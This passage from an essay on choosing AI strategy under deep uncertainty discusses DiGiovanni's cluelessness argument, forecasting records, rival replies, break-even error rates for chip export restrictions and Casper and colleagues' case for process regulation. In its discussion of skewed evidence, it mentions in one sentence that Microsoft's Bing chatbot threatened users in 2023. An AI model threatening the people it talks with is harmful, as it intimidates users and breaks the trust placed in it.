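The research therefore looks good or bad depending on a value that, according to DiGiovanni, nobody can determine precisely. In another of his examples, the values stay the same, but the sign changes because the research turns out to make an AI takeover more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent.

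DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, because his point is that the evidence doesn't provide better ones. The example therefore illustrates indeterminacy but doesn't show that it affects AI control. The result depends heavily on the value of 0.7 for a future in which AI takes power. With that value, a future under benevolent people has to be worth more than 1.42, about twice as much, for the research to help. If an AI takeover is worth 0 instead, anything above 0.02 is enough. Someone whose main concern is the people alive today would presumably value a takeover far below zero, and could easily judge whether the research helps or harms, as long as it does make a takeover less likely.

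Other philosophers think the evidence narrows the ranges much further. Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, don't believe any reasonable set of probabilities would imply that efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

When the value of a chip restriction ranges from bad to good, the restriction and inaction are incomparable, which is different from being equally attractive. If two options are equally attractive, a slight improvement to one makes it preferable. For example, if the restriction had an expected value of exactly zero, a guaranteed extra benefit of 1 unit would make it worth adopting. But if its value ranges from −40 to +60, the extra unit changes the range to −39 to +61, which still includes both bad and good values, so the two options remain incomparable.

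For the same reason, DiGiovanni rejects the suggestion that unknown effects cancel out because nobody knows which way they point. If they balanced exactly, any newly discovered consideration would upset the balance. The discovery should also change what people expect of the considerations they haven't yet found, but it isn't clear by how much or in which direction, because the known considerations aren't a representative sample of all considerations.

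DiGiovanni doesn't think unawareness prevents people from making ordinary decisions. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't list everything that might happen, but they understand roughly what food does to the body, and any sensible way of filling in the missing details supports the same decision. He thinks people lack such an understanding of the whole future, and the pessimistic induction is part of his case for distrusting their judgment about it. Values such as honesty and compassion can still guide them, because those don't depend on adding up all the consequences.

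Even if DiGiovanni is right, it doesn't follow that AI strategy judgments are usually wrong. He denies that the evidence supports definite odds on whether a policy such as chip restrictions will do more good than harm. The restrictions will still make the world better, make it worse or make no difference, whether or not anyone could have known which in advance. If the chance that a restriction does harm could reasonably be put anywhere from 20% to 80%, the claim that restrictions help is unjustified but may well be true. The argument from trials depends on the share of judgments that are false, and DiGiovanni's argument doesn't support any particular share.

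### Betting without a frequency

A natural reply to all three claims is that people assign probabilities to one-off events all the time. A bookmaker can offer odds on a single election, and a government has to decide about chips whether or not anyone has counted similar decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this, including, in principle, probabilities for unique events, but they object to basing public policy on estimates that nobody can justify.

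DiGiovanni explains in *Should you go with your best guess?* that by degrees of belief he doesn't mean the odds at which someone would accept a bet. Someone forced to bet on whether a chip restriction will backfire might settle on 40% and keep their bets consistent with one another, but another well-informed person might settle on 70% and be just as consistent. As Hájek argued about reference classes, treating probability as personal belief still leaves the question of which beliefs the evidence supports.

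A stronger argument is that refusing to compare options can leave someone worse off. Suppose a government holds licence A+, which is slightly better than licence A, and considers licence B incomparable with both. It has no reason to refuse to swap A+ for B, and later no reason to refuse to swap B for A. After both swaps, it has a worse licence than the one it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some conclude that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes people should judge each choice only by its future consequences. A government that also considers its past choices can refuse A because it remembers giving up A+.

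That seems a fair answer, though it has the odd result that a government's past trades affect which option it may choose now. In any case, the money pump is a reason to have some ranking, not a reason to think any particular ranking is right. A person could escape every money pump by deciding that all chip restrictions are harmful. Rules for consistent choice can guide how someone uses an error rate, but the rate has to come from somewhere else.

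### Whether forecasting skill transfers

Forecasting tournaments offer better evidence that people can know something about events with no close precedent. Superforecasters predict wars and elections better than chance, without listing every way events could go and often without a formal model. Michael Dickens sees a continuum from dice through politics to the far future, with no principled point at which past accuracy should stop counting as evidence altogether. Next year's politics will also be unprecedented in some respects, yet people accept past accuracy as evidence about it. Aldred and Tremlett list Dickens's essay among the entries that judges shortlisted in the competition on DiGiovanni's argument.

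DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree but thinks the degree matters. The length of a war depends on social forces that forecasters have seen many times, but whether an AI regulation improves the far future may depend on how a new kind of intelligence develops, which nobody has seen. DiGiovanni is more convincing on this point, because a forecaster can do slightly better than chance and still be too imprecise to tell which of two actions is better. But Dickens is right that some forecasting skill probably carries over to questions that resemble ordinary politics, such as how China will respond to the next round of chip controls.

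The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of how far skilled forecasters can agree. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and gave them months to argue with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report the following results.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
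| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper figure is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower one, and the organizers reported that few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. If the participants had shared a skill at this kind of question, months of discussion should have brought them closer together. But they were disagreeing about the size of the risk, and two people who put it at 0.4% and 12% might still agree that a particular measure would lower it. The tournament's headline numbers don't show how often such people would agree.

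Forecasts about AI are more accurate when the question is narrow and the answer arrives soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median prediction for several tests of AI ability with the results. Forecasters expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40%, and it reached 40.7%. They were a little low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, with a forecast of 60% and a result of 72.6%. Their worst miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting such milestones is worthwhile because a good record on some of them is evidence about others.

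But predicting how capable AI will be is different from predicting what a policy will do about it. Forecasts of effects have a less encouraging record in this field, as the experts' forecasts for METR's early 2025 trial showed. One result on Covid-19 policies is more encouraging. Researchers rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, a method meant for questions whose answers come late or never, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that these forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. But epidemics had happened before, and forecasters knew a good deal about how they spread.

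### Three ways to choose anyway

EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collects published essays from the competition. The strongest mostly accept that expected values may be ranges and discuss whether people can still choose sensibly. Aldred and Tremlett say that none of the winners changed the judges' minds much, but two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and his colleague Jesse Clifton, so the panel was hard to persuade.

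Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about coin tosses. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves 1 life for certain. Under DiGiovanni's rule, neither gamble is better than the certain option, because each does worse under some assignment of probabilities. But you could toss a coin to choose between the gambles. Whatever the chance that the claim is true, the coin toss saves 50 lives in expectation, so by the same rule it is better than saving 1 for certain. Even someone clueless about the claim can therefore rule out the certain option.

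Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities. Clifton thought the argument was neat but the recommendation was weak. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best under one assignment and terrible under another that favours leaving and campaigning for a pause, and the rule would allow either choice. It can eliminate half-measures that nobody has a good reason to prefer, but the important disputes in AI strategy are between actions that each look best to some well-informed people.

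Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, attacks the requirement that every assignment must agree. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he imagines an action that might prevent an enormous amount of torture and at worst would add a nanosecond of it. DiGiovanni's rule treats this action as incomparable with doing nothing, which is hard to accept. Vinding would say instead that an action can be better to a degree. For a range that includes zero, one simple measure is

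degree = midpoint of the range / half its width

A range of −1 to 100 scores 0.98, while the chip restriction, with a range of −40 to 60, scores 0.2. Even a small improvement raises the score, since an extra benefit of 1 unit takes the restriction to 0.22. The score measures how far the range leans towards good outcomes. It isn't the probability of being right, so subtracting it from one doesn't give the error rate.

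Vinding suggests comparing two actions by which one's range has the higher midpoint. Clifton objected that the answer can then depend on something unrelated to the choice. This example of Vinding's covers four probability assignments, and Z is an event that happens whichever action is chosen.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
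| Action B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A together with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B together with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Action A has the higher midpoint without Z and action B has it with Z, even though Z adds the same amount to both under each assignment. Vinding thinks this may be defensible and points out that other graded measures are possible. DiGiovanni worries instead that if the ends of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague, nobody can say whether a strategy leans towards good or bad, so a graded measure can't be applied. Vinding's torture case still seems a good reason to doubt that unanimity is required, but it doesn't help much with an AI company whose possible harms and benefits are both enormous.

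The other second-place essay, by an author writing as Impartial Partially, argues that we should set aside effects we can't judge. On this view, altruistic reasons come from individual people, so an action is preferable if it is better for someone and clearly worse for no one. The judges doubted that this would settle many real choices. A donation for malaria nets seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, because it changes who is born and how they live.

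Ville Kokko's *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* proposes that people should decide by the consequences they can foresee, since the others can't give them a reason to choose either way. DiGiovanni had already objected that consequences can be divided up in many ways, and that different divisions can favour different actions. Kokko answers that a consequence should count only if someone can give it a meaningful likelihood. DiGiovanni says that people do have some information about the troublesome consequences. They know of reasons to expect both good and bad effects from a faster AI race, but can't tell how to weigh them. Kokko's test will be hardest to apply in these cases. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* defends ordinary judgment more generally, on the grounds that a person who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a determined sceptic would have almost no beliefs left.

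Medical trials already follow something like Kokko's rule, since they ignore the effects that patients' descendants will have on the far future. If trials had to include those effects, medicine would have no reversal rate either. An error rate for AI strategy that covered only foreseeable effects, such as whether a restricted country gets fewer chips, would be more comparable to the medical rates, and researchers could record at least some of the outcomes. But DiGiovanni points out that a short time limit doesn't guarantee familiar effects, because AI could change the world beyond recognition within ten years. A rate limited to foreseeable effects would also leave out the distant effects that lead many people to found AI companies or restrict chips.

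## What a reversal rate would change in a decision

Governments and founders may not need a precise error rate to decide what to do. If an action is worth taking whether the chance of harm is 13% or 49%, the dispute over the rate doesn't affect the decision.

### The break-even rate

Suppose an action does harm of size H with probability p, and otherwise brings a benefit of size B. Then

expected value = (1 − p)B − pH

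which is positive when

p < B / (B + H)

Leaving costs aside, the action is worth taking if p is below this break-even rate. The rate is 50% if the possible harm equals the benefit, 25% if the harm is three times as large, and about 9% if it is ten times as large.

The table below uses three rates from the medical counts and the 49% from Wiblin's question to Karnofsky. In the last column, p is the chance that the action does nothing.

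| p | Harm equals benefit | Harm is three times the benefit | Failure does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.74B | 0.48B | 0.87B |
| 24% | 0.52B | 0.04B | 0.76B |
| 40% | 0.20B | −0.60B | 0.60B |
| 49% | 0.02B | −0.96B | 0.51B |

When harm and benefit are equal, acting is worthwhile at every rate in the table. A rate of 40% rather than 13% then makes the action less valuable, which matters only if it costs something or competes with other uses of the money. When the harm is three times as large as the benefit, acting is worthwhile at 13% but not at 40%. If failures have no effect, the value of acting never falls below zero.

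Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict chip exports, with stakes invented for illustration. The restriction does 100 units of good if it works and 300 units of harm if it backfires, perhaps by pushing a rival into a reckless race. Lost sales and enforcement cost 10 units either way. At a 24% chance of backfiring, the restriction is worth 76 − 72 − 10 = −6 units, so the government should not impose it.

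But most medical reversals were null results. If, as roughly guessed earlier, a fifth of them did harm, then 5% of the tested practices were harmful and 19% made no difference. The restriction is then worth 76 − 15 − 10 = 51 units, and a government that mistook null results for harms would have rejected a good policy. The size of the harm can matter just as much. If a backfire did 1,500 units of harm, even a 5% chance of one would rule out the restriction.

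Null results may be far more common in AI strategy than in medicine. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a software tool that compares the cost-effectiveness of different causes. One set of starting figures, which users can change, gives work on existential risk a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the work's expected value is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 1% of B. The high chance of a null result brings the expected value closer to zero but can't make it negative.

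When the stakes vary enormously, one extreme outcome can determine the sign of a simulated average. If a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of the simulations may then show a negative average, so running the tool once would be a poor way to find out whether the project is worthwhile.

### Policies that fail together

A cautious government might split its effort among ten smaller policies, each with a tenth of the stakes and a 24% chance of backfiring. The expected value stays the same, but if the policies fail independently, the chance that all ten backfire and do the full 300 units of harm is less than one in a million.

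That protection mostly disappears if the policies share an assumption, such as that slowing a rival down makes AI safer. Suppose the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, in which case all ten policies backfire. If it is true, each policy still has a separate 5% chance of backfiring. Each policy's overall chance of backfiring is again 24% (20% + 80% × 5%), but the chance of the full 300 units of harm is now 20%, only slightly lower than the 24% for a single large policy.

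Choosing policies that depend on different assumptions would help more. If five policies relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten backfire would be about 4%. The number of policies is therefore a poor measure of how well a government or donor has spread the risk.

It also matters whether a measure works only if others adopt it too. Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours the example of ten AI companies with similarly capable models. If three of them protect their models from theft, a foreign government can steal one from the other seven, so the protection achieves little until every company has it. But if three protect their models from sabotage, such as a hidden loyalty to an attacker, the world has three reliable models instead of none. Protection against sabotage is therefore a better bet for someone who expects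 most companies to neglect security.

### Doing nothing

Inaction has a value of zero in these calculations only because they compare the restriction with what would happen without it. Opponents believe the world is better off without the restriction, and nobody has tested that belief either.

Suppose supporters and opponents of a restriction both accept that it would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and that judgments like theirs have the wrong sign 24% of the time. Supporters will conclude that the restriction is worth 52 units before costs, and opponents that it is worth −52. People can use an error rate to decide how far to trust a judgment, but they need some other reason to start with that judgment rather than its opposite.

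When a treatment fails a trial, doctors can usually fall back on an older or simpler one. AI strategy often has no such default. For example, the United States already restricts chip exports, so lifting the controls would itself be a large action with uncertain effects.

Leaving the AI industry is a similar case. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic withdrew from the race, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He would like AI to develop more slowly, but he thinks everyone who shared his worries staying away from AI companies would do harm on balance. People who want Anthropic to stop may well disagree, but they are also predicting the effects of something nobody has tried.

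### Accepting the odds

Karnofsky accepts that his work may do harm and carries on. He describes AI safety as perhaps a 51/49 bet on the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, such a bet is worth on average 2% of that benefit, so the benefit must be 50 units to match a project that is certain to do 1 unit of good. At 60/40 it need only be 5. The exact odds therefore matter a great deal to someone choosing between AI and another cause, though either bet is better on average than doing nothing.

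This fits Karnofsky's other advice. He thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but not by orders of magnitude, because its effects are so uncertain. He suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty to people who want a smaller, more reliable impact. He also thinks someone who would be miserable working on AI and happy in another cause should probably choose the other cause. When he was building GiveWell, some people told him this was crazy given the importance of AI, but he believes GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety.

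The main weakness of this approach is that 51/49 odds leave almost no room for error about the stakes. The bet isn't worth making if the possible harm is more than about 4% larger than the possible benefit, and nobody can compare the two that precisely. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, adds that people should ask whether they have allowed for benefits and harms that nobody has discovered yet. That is sensible, but it doesn't help them decide which way to move their estimate.

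### Proven work and work that teaches

In a 2013 essay, Wildeford recommended proven interventions, or projects that would show what works. A donor can choose a proven intervention by giving to a well-tested health charity. A government deciding on chip policy has no proven option, but it may be able to learn something before it acts.

Suppose it could commission a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the restriction would help or harm, and would restrict chips only if the study came out in favour. There is a 61% chance that the restriction would help and the study correctly finds this, and a 5% chance that it would harm but the study wrongly finds that it would help. After costs, this plan is worth about 40 units, compared with −6 for restricting chips immediately. If a backfire would do only 100 units of harm, acting immediately would be worth 42 units and the study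 would add only 7. Research is worth more when the decision is close and a mistake would have serious consequences.

No study could determine with 80% accuracy whether a chip restriction will make the world safer. Researchers can test parts of the question, such as how quickly a rival's chipmakers are improving, but the results may come too late. METR (2026) says that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles, and governments face a similar problem. If the rival halved the restriction's benefit by stockpiling chips during the study, the plan would be worth about 9 units instead of 40.

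### When people demand too much evidence

A demand for better evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes politicians, investors and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments commit to regulating AI. The paper includes Narayanan and Kapoor in this group, while noting that the group's members disagree about many things.

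Their historical cases are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each, industry promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and argued that there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of delay but later broke with it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction.

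Casper and colleagues also think that the available evidence about AI is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle prejudice in a model's choice of words, are harder to measure than others. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth. Even if each flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

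Casper and colleagues treat two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including a register of the most advanced systems, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

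Casper and colleagues expect such rules to change behaviour as well as reveal it. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. If the law required those documents and let courts compare them with other developers' documents, companies would have a reason to match the best practice in the industry. Some object that this would be a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers had already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements on the list. Others fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed.

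The historical cases are weaker evidence for acting early than they seem. All four dangers turned out to be real, whereas a list of every early warning would include false alarms. And lack of evidence wasn't the main problem with tobacco, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The cases show that companies can misuse a demand for proof, but not how often governments do good by acting without it.

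The argument for process rules is stronger because it doesn't depend on the danger being real. In the chip example, before restricting any sales, a government could require sellers to report where their chips end up. The reports might show that a restriction would be easy to evade, but they couldn't show whether a successful one would make the world safer.

### Steps that can be undone

The government could also impose the restriction for two years and lift it if it seemed to be backfiring. If d is the chance that officials notice a backfire and u is the share of the harm that lifting the restriction would prevent or undo, then

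expected value = (1 − p)B − pH(1 − du) − cost

If there is a 50% chance of noticing a backfire, and noticing it makes 80% of the harm avoidable, the expected harm from a backfire falls from 300 units to 180. At a 24% chance of backfiring, the temporary restriction is then worth about 23 units, compared with −6 for the permanent one.

This assumes that officials never lift a restriction that is working. If they did so 30% of the time and lost the whole benefit, the temporary restriction would be worth nothing. If they guessed, lifting half of all restrictions whether they worked or not, it would be worth −15, less than the permanent one.

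Karnofsky raised a different objection when Wiblin suggested preparing policies for both concentrating and spreading control over AI, so that governments could respond to whichever danger looked larger. He told 80,000 Hours that giving a government such a choice is "not a neutral intervention". A charity that keeps its options open will make the later decision itself, but nobody knows who will run a government by then or what they will want.

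An office that can impose and lift chip restrictions might, for example, use that power to reward friendly companies. A 10% chance of misuse that did 230 units of harm would cancel the temporary restriction's value. The objection is weaker for a restriction that expires automatically, since later officials have less discretion, but a rival who knew the expiry date might wait for it to end.

### Deciding on other grounds

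Because DiGiovanni thinks nobody can say which action is best for everyone over all time, he would set these calculations aside and decide by values such as honesty and compassion. For someone who wants to raise public alarm about AI, honesty rules out exaggerating the danger, whatever the long-run effects of alarm. This approach is less helpful for chip restrictions, because honest and compassionate people disagree about them. A government must have some policy on chips, and if it sets aside the long-run consequences, it may decide on grounds that are no better, such as which companies lobby hardest.

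DiGiovanni says people who reject his argument should work out which part they reject, because the practical advice depends on it. Some think they can legitimately set aside the consequences they can't judge. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop two versions of that idea in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. DiGiovanni thinks this approach arguably favours causes with near-term benefits. In the chip example, the government can foresee the 10 units of lost sales and enforcement costs much better than the effect on safety, so this approach might favour leaving chip sales alone.

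Others think people should always form a best guess about the total consequences. DiGiovanni says they should then look for actions that still seem good after they consider as many remote effects as possible. People who think they can avoid the problem by taking cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, should take those steps. But saving can have side effects too, since other donors might follow the example and miss an opportunity that won't come again.

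DiGiovanni also suggests testing forecasting methods in several fields, some where people have often discovered considerations that overturned their earlier conclusions and some where they rarely have. A method that stayed accurate even where such discoveries were frequent would be a better choice for forecasts about advanced AI than one that worked only in stable fields.
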